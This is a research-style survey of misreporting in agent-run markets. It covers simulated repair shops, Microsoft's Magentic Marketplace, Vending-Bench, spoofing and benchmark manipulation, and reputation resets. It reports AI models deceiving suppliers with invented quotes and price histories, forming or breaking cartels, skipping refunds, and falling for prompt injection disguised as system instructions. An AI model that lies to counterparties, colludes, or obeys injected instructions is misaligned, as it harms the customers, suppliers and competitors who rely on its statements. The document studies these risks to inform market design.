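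The prompts limit what these fraud rates can predict. Every seller was told to find a strategy and stay in character, and sellers in the markets without liability were also told that they were not legally obliged to solve the buyer's problem. A model could take these instructions as a hint to cheat. But telling sellers to care only about fairness nearly eliminated under-treatment, so an operator who wanted honest service could probably get it from the same model.

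It is less clear whether an operator could afford to run an honest seller. Fair-minded sellers broke even without verifiability. With it, they earned $0.85 a round, compared with $0.69 for default sellers and $0.54 for selfish ones. But all four sellers in a market had the same instructions, so honest sellers never faced the competition from cheating ones that makes Akerlof's market for lemons collapse.

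### Quick offers and false credentials

The repair shops could advertise only prices. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, businesses also have descriptions that every customer's agent can read, so the descriptions form a small pool of shared information. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a catalogue, questions the restaurants' agents, receives proposals and pays for one. The meal is worth twice its average price to the customer if the restaurant meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

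Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they conversed with other agents and were given the three best matches for each request. With an ordinary keyword search, showing agents 100 results instead of three reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that haste is part of the reason. Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever took the third. The researchers put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although GPT-4.1 showed a weaker preference when hiring contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first in some tests. A buyer that ignores later offers can't use them to check the first one. A restaurant's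 agent that immediately claims the restaurant has live music could therefore beat one that checks first, though the experiment didn't test this.

It did test false descriptions, which the researchers wrote. One version of a restaurant's page included a false Michelin listing and James Beard nomination. Another included made-up reviews and "50,000+ satisfied customers", and a third included a false warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more used prompt injection, with text disguised as system instructions to choose the restaurant, or to avoid its rivals because of an E. coli outbreak and an FBI investigation.

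Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of this. GPT-4.1 was nearly as resistant, and so was Gemini 2.5 Flash, except against the stronger injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that used prompt injection. They also paid more to businesses that used ordinary false advertising, and the two open models were especially susceptible to fake credentials and reviews. Each condition had only five runs, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the three resistant models and the other three is large.

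An agent can resist a fake award without detecting that it is fake if it gives no weight to any award, but then a restaurant with a real Michelin listing gains nothing from it. The test included no real awards, so it couldn't show whether agents could tell the two apart. Prices came from generated menus and agents learned nothing from earlier orders, so the test also couldn't show whether buyers would come to distrust award claims and pay less at restaurants that made them.

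### Training a model on what sells

People wrote the lies in Microsoft's test, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win sales would make it produce more lies of its own. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two pitches for the same product and chose one. The first training method taught the model to write more like the winning pitches. The second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the customers' reasons. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

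GPT-4o then compared pitches for 1,024 new products with the original descriptions and flagged false claims. One trained model, for example, described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the original description didn't mention a material. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 pitches.

| Model and training | Gain in share of contests won | False claims before | False claims after |
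|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winners only | 0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winners only | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. However, the two figures come from Llama models trained by two different methods. The 14% is a relative increase in pitches with false claims, from 2.28% to 2.60%. This increase is uncertain because GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged the same number before and after training, 26 of 1,024. Qwen's false claims increased more clearly, but its sales hardly rose.

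El and Zou found better evidence when they repeated the training with simulated customers defined by age, income and education instead of short biographies. With text feedback, Llama's false claims rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every count after training was higher than every count before it. Its share of contests won rose by 7.1 points. The other three combinations of model and training showed smaller increases, well within the variation between counts.

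Training models to make sales probably encourages false claims, but these models started from a low rate and gained most of their sales in other ways. An extra false claim in about one pitch per hundred cannot account for a seven-point gain in sales. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, possibly because they found them better written. The effect on honesty looks much larger in the bargaining agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit, perhaps because a bargainer can profit directly when an opponent misjudges the bargainer's limit.

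The simulated customers never received the products, so they couldn't return a watch case that turned out to be plastic or warn anyone about it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications and so discourage them. The sales pitches also included no prices, so a seller could compete only through what it said.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders by email and sets prices. Suppliers may cheat it or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

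Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) is the most recent detailed account of dishonesty. None of the three models colluded on prices, but all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The invented price histories are clearly misreports. Not telling a supplier about a duplicate shipment counts here as withholding information, unless the supplier asks about it.

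Earlier models told similar lies. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut, although it had also bought from competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. Claude Opus 5 also invented rival quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Most of these lies concern prices elsewhere, so a supplier who believes them misjudges the going rate as well as getting a worse deal.

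Models also misled their rivals. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. In July's test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that it punish Opus. Over all the runs, though, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi K3. Customers suffered mostly from unpaid refunds. Opus 5 refunded just $8.54 in six Arena runs.

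The 40% price cut shows that a single lie can be profitable, but the dishonest models did not consistently earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier kind of deception in Claude Opus 4.8, which earned less than its predecessors. The lying returned in Fable 5, but it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Arena. Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers but earned an average of $9,235, less than Opus 5 and well below GPT-6 Sol's $14,428.

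These incidents were selected from a few runs, without a count of how many messages were honest. September's comparison used six solo runs per model and four Arena games. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that results varied widely between runs of the same model in the original version of the test. In another set of Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two models equally prone to collusion would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

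The set-up also gives agents little reason for restraint. The page *Andon Labs* quotes an Arena prompt that threatens to shut down the less profitable agents. In July's test, management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never did.

Several models also knew that no real person could lose money. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were part of the simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, remembered the research paper about the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, ordered too cautiously to get bulk prices, and came 12th. Awareness of the simulation therefore seems to have made one model less scrupulous and the other too cautious, and neither reaction is good evidence of how they would treat a real supplier.

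### Whether one agent's lies encourage others

If agents imitate each other, a few dishonest sellers could cause more damage than their own reports do. When a marketplace leaves a false listing up, other sellers could learn what they can get away with. But a rival usually can't tell that the listing is false, or whether it has brought in customers.

The trading simulations provide little evidence about imitation. Erlei and Meub's selfish sellers cheated nearly every time from the start, so fraud could hardly spread, and sellers could not see how their rivals treated customers. The vending tests come closer to showing imitation, because one model drew another into misconduct. In the five Arena runs that Andon Labs first reported for Fable 5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, and GPT-5.5 always refused.

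Misreporting can also spread without imitation. If false claims win sales and each firm trains its agent on its own results, as El and Zou did, each agent may learn to make false claims independently. Sellers can read a rival's public listing much more easily than its emails to a supplier, so they are more likely to copy false statements in shared records than lies told in private.

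## False orders and quotes in simulated financial markets

In the simulated shops, most lies reached one customer, supplier or rival at a time. A financial exchange shows every trader the same list of offers, so a researcher can add one false offer and measure how much it costs traders who never deal with the one who placed it.

### The order book

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A trader might submit an order to buy one share for $99 or less. If somebody is already offering to sell at $99 or below, the two trade immediately at the earlier order's price. Otherwise the new order stays in the book until a seller accepts it or the trader cancels it.

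Traders read the order book because other people's orders reflect some of what those people know. Each trader has only a rough estimate of what a share is worth. If a large number of buyers have orders just below the current price, many of them probably think the share is worth at least what they bid, so a trader with a lower estimate has reason to raise it.

As in bargaining, a false offer is risky because someone may accept it. Spoofers, who place orders they don't intend to fill, avoid this risk by cancelling in time, so their orders carry almost as little risk as talk. American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao in 2015 over a program that allegedly placed about $200 million of orders and changed them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The United States banned spoofing in 2010, but it is hard to prove because honest traders cancel most of their orders too. Wang, Hoang and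 colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, cite a finding that 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq are cancelled and that the median order lasts less than a second.

### A market with one spoofer

Wang and colleagues extended a model from an earlier paper by Wang and Wellman (2017). In the model, either 28 or 65 ordinary traders buy and sell one asset over 10,000 time steps. The asset's true value starts at 100,000, moves at random and tends to drift back toward that level. Each trader arrives about once every 200 steps and sees the true value with some error. Traders also have private reasons to hold more or less of the asset, so many trades benefit both sides. At the end, each unit a trader holds is worth the asset's final true value.

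Some traders set their prices from their own estimates plus a random markup, and use the book only to accept a good current offer. Others learn from it. A trader of this second kind looks at recent orders and estimates the chance that a bid at price P would succeed:

chance = successes / (successes + failures)

The successes are past bids at or below P that sellers accepted, plus offers to sell at or below P. The failures are bids at or above P that went unfilled. The trader then picks the price that maximises its profit per unit multiplied by this chance.

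Suppose a buyer remembers eight successes and two failures for bids of $99, and so estimates an 80% chance that another bid at that price will be filled. A spoofer then places a false order to buy 200 units at $100. If the buyer counts each unit as an unfilled bid, the estimate falls to 8 in 210, or about 4%, and the buyer will offer more.

The simulated spoofer does this from step 1,000 onwards. It keeps an order for 200 units just below the best genuine bid, in a book that otherwise holds an average of 12 or 30 orders on each side. Ordinary traders sell one unit at a time, so they always meet the genuine bid first. When that bid is gone, the spoofer cancels its order and places a new one before anyone else arrives. Real spoofers can't react instantly, so unlike this one, they run some risk of having their false orders filled.

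### Higher prices and lower gains

Wang and colleagues ran each market twice, with the same arrivals, values and estimates, and added the spoofer only the second time to isolate the effect of the false orders. The spoofer raised prices in every environment where some traders learned from the order book. Prices rose more with 28 traders than with 65, because a thin order book contains less genuine information to offset the false order.

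The distortion tended to grow for a while when most traders were learning from the order book, because misled buyers raised their bids and other traders took those bids as confirmation. If most traders relied on their own estimates instead, their orders partly corrected the error. The distortion also levelled off or shrank towards the end, when traders had seen enough of the true value to rely less on the book.

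In the 65-trader markets, traders who learned from the order book together lost an average of 238, while those who ignored it gained 40 because they could sell to misled buyers. The net loss was about half a percent of all gains from trade. In the 28-trader markets, the first group lost 184 and the second gained 19.

The spoofer gained little from its false orders. In separate runs, it bought one unit, spoofed for 1,000 steps and then sold the unit. With 65 traders, spoofing raised its average profit from 46.3 to 50.5. A spoofer with more units to sell would earn more, but even one that sells a single unit misleads everyone who reads the order book.

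*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) found a similar pattern in a separate simulation with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the order book. Spoofing hurt the fast traders, and larger false orders hurt them more, up to a limit. *The Effect of Liquidity* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful in markets with plenty of genuine orders.

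### Whether traders stop reading the book

The paired runs held every trader's strategy fixed. In practice, traders who kept losing money might stop relying on the order book, so Wang and colleagues also looked for the mix of strategies that would persist with and without a spoofer.

1. They wrote 11 strategies. Seven ignored past orders and four learned from them, with memories of different lengths.
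2. They simulated markets in which everyone used the same strategy, and recorded the average profit over thousands of runs.
3. They checked whether one trader could earn more by switching. If so, they added the better strategy and looked for a mix in which every strategy in use did equally well.
4. They repeated this until no strategy on the list would have paid a lone switcher more.

The result is an approximate equilibrium, found using four or five representative players in place of the full set of traders to keep the computation manageable. The share of traders who learn from the order book in equilibrium shows how useful the book still is to them, much as Grossman and Stiglitz's traders buy information only while it is profitable. The table gives the results for 65 traders, with gains as a percentage of the most that the traders could have achieved. Some markets had more than one equilibrium.

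| Swings in true value | Error in traders' own estimates | Share learning from book, no spoofer | Share with spoofer | Gains, no spoofer | Gains with spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 71–95% | 70% | 98.8–99.2% | 98.5–98.8% |
| Small | Medium | 79–83% | 80% | 99.0–99.4% | 98.7% |
| Small | Large | 94% | 74–80% | 98.7% | 98.9–99.0% |
| Medium | Small | 57% | 41–50% | 98.3% | 98.0–98.1% |
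| Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% | 98.2–98.3% | 97.9% |
| Medium | Large | 86% | 75–76% | 99.4% | 98.9–99.0% |
| Large | Small | 37% | 0% or 29% | 97.5% | 90.8% or 96.1% |
| Large | Medium | 32–37% | 0% | 96.8–97.4% | 92.1% |
| Large | Large | 89% | 71% | 98.7% | 99.1% |

In seven of the nine environments, most of the traders who had learned from the order book kept doing so, and total gains changed by less than one percentage point. The book was still useful to traders despite the false orders, which is why spoofing was still worthwhile.

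The other two environments, where the true value swung widely and traders' own estimates were fairly good, are more worrying. The order book was only moderately useful there to begin with, and false orders could make it not worth reading at all. Gains then fell by about five to seven points. Since nobody was learning from the orders, this loss came from giving up the genuine information in the book, not from being misled. When the researchers removed the learning strategies from these markets without adding a spoofer, gains were about as low, at 92% to 93%.

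The search doesn't find every equilibrium, so traders might have abandoned the order book in these markets even without spoofing. Several of the 28-trader markets had an equilibrium with no learners when there was no spoofer. But the lowest total gains in the table occur when traders abandon the book, not when they misread it. A researcher studying an abandoned market would also see the spoofer move prices very little, and might conclude that spoofing was harmless.

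### Hiding part of the book

An exchange could make spoofing harder by showing traders less of the order book. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that hides the best few prices on each side, so that a spoofer can't see where to place an order safely. In the market with small swings and poor private estimates, hiding only the best price made spoofing unprofitable, and traders' gains rose slightly. In a market with large swings, hiding the best four prices led every trader to stop relying on the book, which the rule was meant to prevent, and gains fell by about 5%.

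Traders can also protect themselves by ignoring the second-best price in the order book, where spoofers usually place their orders. They lose little by doing so. In the market with small swings and poor private estimates, total gains under spoofing were about 1% higher when everyone ignored that price than when everyone read the whole book. This protection depends on the spoofer continuing to place its orders there.

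### Benchmarks built from trades

Many contracts depend on a benchmark, a single published figure such as the average price of a day's trades. Suppose ten traders each buy one unit of an asset at $100, its true value, and an eleventh buys one at $110 to push up the average. The average rises to $100.91. The eleventh trader overpays by $10 but gains $909 if they also hold contracts that pay the benchmark price on 1,000 units. The seller of the overpriced unit gets the $10, and the other side of the contracts loses the $909.

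The eleventh trade is real, and the exchange records it correctly. It still counts as a misreport here because the buyer knows the asset is worth $100 and pays more so that people who see the record will overvalue it.

In general, overpaying by d on one unit out of N raises the average by d/N. A trader with contracts on C units gains C × d/N and pays d, so the manipulation is profitable whenever C is larger than N, whatever the size of the overpayment. Averaging over a longer period, one remedy in the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014), makes N larger. With 100 honest trades instead of ten, the same overpayment earns $99, still far more than it costs.

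If the benchmark counted every trade equally, the manipulator could split the one unit into ten trades of a tenth of a unit, all at $110. Ten of the 20 trades would then be false, and the average would rise to $105 at the same $10 cost. If the benchmark weights each trade by its size, splitting has no effect and the average stays at $100.91. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) gives a theoretical basis for this volume-weighted average, which exchanges already use widely. In the 2014 version, Duffie and Dworczak showed that it is the best unbiased weighted average if the benchmark's administrator can't detect or prevent splitting.

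Their analysis leaves out rules, such as the median, that treat a trade differently because of its price. In the example, the odd trade doesn't affect the median, which stays at $100. But a manipulator who buys 11 units at $110 moves the median to $110, at a cost of $110 and for a gain of $10,000. The same purchases would raise the average only to $105.24. *Optimal Benchmark Design* (2025) finds that the best rule depends on what manipulation costs. If tampering with a price has both a fixed cost and a cost that grows with the distortion, the best benchmark can be a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest prices before averaging. It should drop more prices when the fixed cost matters more.

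### Libor

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, could be distorted without even one overpriced trade. Each day, a panel of large banks stated the interest rate at which they thought they could borrow from one another. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. More than $300 trillion of loans and other contracts depended on the result, and the banks that supplied the figures held many of those contracts.

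This was close to cheap talk from senders with a stake in the result. Dropping extreme answers from the average gave limited protection, because a bank that raised its answer from the middle of the range to the top brought another bank's high answer, previously excluded, into the average. Investigations led to large fines and criminal convictions, although courts later overturned some convictions. Regulators then pushed for benchmarks based on real transactions, such as the Secured Overnight Financing Rate in the United States.

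Manipulating a transaction costs money, whereas a bank could misstate its Libor rate for free. But the eleven trades show that this cost can be trivial compared with the value of the contracts at stake. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) note in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* that traders have also been accused of manipulating two transaction-based benchmarks, one for exchange rates and one for the volatility of American shares.

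Shearer and colleagues simulated such a benchmark. Ten ordinary traders and one manipulator traded a single asset, and the benchmark was the volume-weighted average price. The manipulator also held contracts on 40 units, so it raised or lowered the prices in its orders to move the benchmark in its favor. It gained more on its contracts than it lost on its trades. The ordinary traders gained as a group, because they could sell to the manipulator for too much or buy from it for too little.

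The people who lost were on the other side of the manipulator's contracts and took no part in the market. The participants who could see the odd trades were profiting from them, which undercuts the usual hope that participants will police a market they depend on.

### Programs that learn to manipulate

The manipulator in that model followed a rule that the researchers wrote. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) also had a program learn a strategy through reinforcement learning. The manipulator again did worse in the market and much better on the benchmark, at the expense of outsiders. A trading agent rewarded for the combined value of its trades and contracts might therefore learn to manipulate the benchmark even if its operator never asked it to.

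Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, argue that any learning algorithm could come to manipulate an order book unintentionally. In their model, each order looks innocent by itself and is manipulative only as part of a particular sequence. They find that conditions on Nasdaq are conducive to this. A law that requires proof of intent would be hard to apply to such a program, but the definition of misreporting used here covers it, because an order that the program will nearly always withdraw gives other traders a false signal of demand.

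In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a method that calculates the best trades from a model of the market. Neither method found the opportunities for manipulation when prices were very volatile, and the calculation did better when volatility was low. But reinforcement learning did better when the calculation had to rely on imperfect estimates from data, as real traders normally do.

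### Less informative prices without a false statement

AI traders can also make prices less informative by trading less on what they know. In Albert Kyle's standard model of trading, some traders know what an asset is worth and others trade for unrelated reasons. A dealer sees only the total of their orders and sets the price from that. If three informed traders compete in a single round, the price removes 75% of the uncertainty about the asset's value. If they instead limit their combined trading to what one informed trader would do, the price removes only 50%, and they earn more in total.

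Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders in a repeated version of this market with reinforcement-learning programs. The programs learned to hold back without communicating or being told to cooperate. This happened in two ways.

In some markets, the programs learned to punish each other. Each traded cautiously until the price suggested that another had traded aggressively, then traded aggressively itself for a while. This is possible only when the programs can tell from prices how others have traded, so it appeared in markets with little random trading and many investors who ignored information about the asset's value.

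Elsewhere, the programs held back because they learned badly. A program that traded aggressively and lost money through bad luck would drop the strategy and seldom try it again. Because the programs all learned in the same way, they all became too cautious and profited from it. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), this second kind of restraint persists even in efficient markets, where threats of punishment don't work.

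Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the researchers themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair as a point of law or ordinary usage, but it doesn't affect the finding that anyone who relies on the price learns less from it.

Withholding information and keeping prices high are not misreporting. A trader who knows that a share is worth $110 and buys only a few shares has withheld information but conveyed nothing false. Two shops that both charge $12 for a lamp they could profitably sell for $9 really will sell it for $12. A record of those prices is accurate, even though it is a poor guide to what lamps cost to supply.

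Retail pricing programs can also learn to collude. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two competing sellers whose programs saw only market prices and their own profits. The programs could reach high, collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other seller even once.

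Misreporting and collusion can need opposite remedies. Publishing accurate prices quickly makes false ones easier to spot, but it also helps sellers notice and punish a rival who undercuts them. Misreporting sometimes works against collusion, as when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in the vending-machine test and then undercut it.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models act as sellers in a market with an order book. The sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other and when the prompt applied some kinds of pressure. Models differed in how readily they colluded. A platform could read the sellers' messages, but there would be no messages to read if programs learned to compete less aggressively from prices alone.

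### From exchanges to shopping agents

Wang and colleagues' results on which traders keep using the order book assume that traders change strategy whenever another pays better, which language models may not do. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira had language models trade shares in a simulated market with an order book. They kept to whatever strategy their instructions gave them, such as buying undervalued shares or following recent trends. The GPT-5.1 customers in the repair-shop experiment also kept returning to shops that cheated them. A shopping agent told to consult ratings might therefore keep consulting them after they had stopped being useful. That would reduce the harm caused by agents abandoning ratings but increase the harm caused by misleading ratings, at least until the agent's operator noticed.

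Independent judgement may also be scarcer among shopping agents. In the spoofing simulations, traders who ignored the order book limited the damage because they made their own estimates and their errors were unrelated. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that traders running the same model may make the same errors, which a market can't average out. Meta's Muse already placed more than half of the agent orders in Forter's latest count. If a false listing misleads one copy of an agent, it will probably mislead most of the other copies.

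Retail markets also lack the correction that occurs on exchanges when traders sell overpriced shares. In the simulation, traders kept observing the asset's true value, and their accounts were settled at that value at the end. No one announces the true value of retail goods such as used bicycles.

A shop can do something like spoofing by advertising a bicycle at $50 to make rivals cut their prices or to attract customers, then claiming it has just been sold whenever someone tries to buy it. As on an exchange, the false offer costs almost nothing if the seller can withdraw it in time. A platform could remove much of the advantage by requiring sellers to honour any listing a buyer accepts.

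Price histories for used goods are easy to manipulate because they usually contain few sales. Suppose ten folding bikes have sold for $65 each, and a seller with several more "sells" one to himself for $120. This raises the average to $70. He gets the $120 back, minus the platform's fee, which is $12 if it charges 10%. If buyers pay the average price, he recovers the fee by selling three more bikes at $70. A shopping agent that used the median would still estimate the price at $65, and the seller would need 11 false sales, costing $132 in fees, to raise the median to $120.

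## Reputation when an agent can change its identity

The seller who "bought" his own folding bike for $120 needed a second account. A new account would also help him once buyers found out about the fake sale, because a bad record reduces a seller's future sales only if customers can connect it to him. People have always been able to change names online, but the operator of an AI agent can automate the change by registering a new agent that runs the same model with the same instructions.

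### What it costs to start again

Suppose an agent earns $10 a period from customers who trust it. Its discount factor is 0.95, which means that it values a dollar next period at 95 cents today. It can cheat for a one-off gain, drop its name and register a new one, but it then earns nothing for k periods, counting the current one, while it rebuilds its reputation. Leaving aside any fee for the new identity, honesty pays if the gain is less than

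10 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ) / (1 − 0.95)

This limit is about $128 if rebuilding takes 20 periods but only about $20 if it takes two, so faster rebuilding makes many more frauds worthwhile. An agent that has rebuilt its reputation faces the same choice as before, so it can profit from the same fraud repeatedly.

Other buyers also lose information. Complaints about the old name stay on record and are accurate, but they are no longer useful as warnings because nobody will deal with that name again.

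### What honest newcomers pay

How long an agent takes to rebuild its reputation depends on how customers treat strangers. Friedman and Resnick modelled a community whose members meet in random pairs in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Two members who cooperate earn 1 each. A member who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

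Members with permanent names can keep each other honest by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. But when members can change names freely, a cheat can return in the next round as an apparent newcomer. The community can deter this by requiring newcomers to cooperate with established members who cheat them. A member gains 1 by cheating, but returns as a newcomer in the next round and loses 1 instead of earning 1. Honest newcomers also lose 1, and each meeting between a newcomer and an established member produces a total of 1 instead of 2.

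Friedman and Resnick proved that if even a few members of a community are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers earn trust does. In theory, a community could trust newcomers fully by threatening to end all cooperation forever after a single offence, but one vandal or typing error would then trigger the threat.

An honest newcomer in the $10 example also waits k periods for customers. A wait of 20 periods deters a $128 fraud, but it also reduces the value of every honest entrant's business by $128, from $200 to $72. A seller with start-up costs above $72 will stay out.

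An entry fee can replace the wait, so customers can trust newcomers at once. But to deter a $100 fraud when rebuilding takes two periods, a platform would have to charge about $80 for each identity. Celine, with a single $65 bicycle to sell, wouldn't pay it. Friedman and Resnick also object that fees exclude people who expect to gain little from taking part.

### When a good reputation becomes tempting

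A better reputation brings an agent more business, which also lets it steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models both effects. An agent's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them). The volume of business, v, grows with both level and maturity, and an agent with excellent ratings but hardly any history attracts very little business.

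In each period, the agent chooses between two payoffs:

- **Honesty:** fv, where f is its fee as a share of the business, minus the cost of good service and of tying up money in a stake.
- **Cheating:** (θ − s)v − R, where θ is the share of the business it can take, s is the share it forfeits as a stake, and R is the cost of resetting its identity.

After cheating, the agent restarts under a new identity with a low reputation level and maturity. The table applies shares from Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples to an agent that can handle up to $1,000 of business a period. The agent charges 6%, can steal 70% and pays $50 to reset its identity. Reputations in this example change so slowly that a new identity stays at $10 of business a period. The example omits the cost of good service.

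| Business per period | Discount factor | Stake | Value of honesty | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.9 | None | $180 | $165 |
| $1,000 | 0.9 | None | $600 | $655 |
| $1,000 | 0.95 | None | $1,200 | $661 |
| $1,000 | 0.9 | $100 | $570 | $555 |

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the agent is honest while it is small and cheats once it is large, even though cheating loses it almost all of its future business. Without stakes, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − δ). Here θ is 0.7 and f/(1 − δ) is 0.06/0.1, or 0.6. If δ is 0.95, f/(1 − δ) rises to 1.2 and a better reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest. Gatta and colleagues link the discount factor to how often customers arrive, so reputation should work better for an agent with a steady stream of small jobs than for one with a few large ones.

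A $100 stake is enough to keep the large agent honest in this example. But if tying up the money costs 3% a period, every honest agent of that size loses $3 of its $60 fee. Gatta and colleagues also found that a higher required stake doesn't lead honest agents to put more effort into their service, and may lead them to put in less, because a stake makes extra business less profitable. The researchers therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

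An agent that cheats can do even better by keeping its old name than by taking a new one. If the fraud adds only one bad rating to a long record, the agent keeps most of its customers. In the full model, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when cheats were forced to start again under a new name.

The 70% figure applies better to an agent that steals customers' money than to one that lies about a bicycle's latch, because the lying agent can gain only part of the price. But a lie about the latch is also harder to detect, and the model assumes that cheating always damages the agent's reputation. An agent that expected some of its lies to go undetected would have less to lose by cheating.

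### Public registries of agents

Several systems now let agents build up a record outside any one company's platform. They run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. The main standard is still a draft. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries for each blockchain:

- The Identity Registry gives an agent a token that points to a file describing the agent and its services.
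- The Reputation Registry lets any account, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators, leave a numerical score with labels that say what it measures.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

Two related standards handle payments. Software can use x402 to pay for a service as part of an ordinary web request, and ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator accepts the work.

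ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks in August, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) put the total above 550,000 by October. Few of these identities seem to be working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and score on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and found that none had a Validation Registry in use.

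| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who share a source of funds | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from those reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
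| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving one score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A score without evidence may still be true, since the standard makes evidence optional. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 uses for USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some customers may pay from one account and review from another, but feedback from real customers is probably a small fraction of the total.

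The figures on shared funding are less certain. Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer, then treated reviewers with a common source as a possible coordinated campaign. This method could also link strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange. Where an agent also had other feedback, the suspect scores raised its average by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain, where the pattern does not fit owners promoting their own agents.

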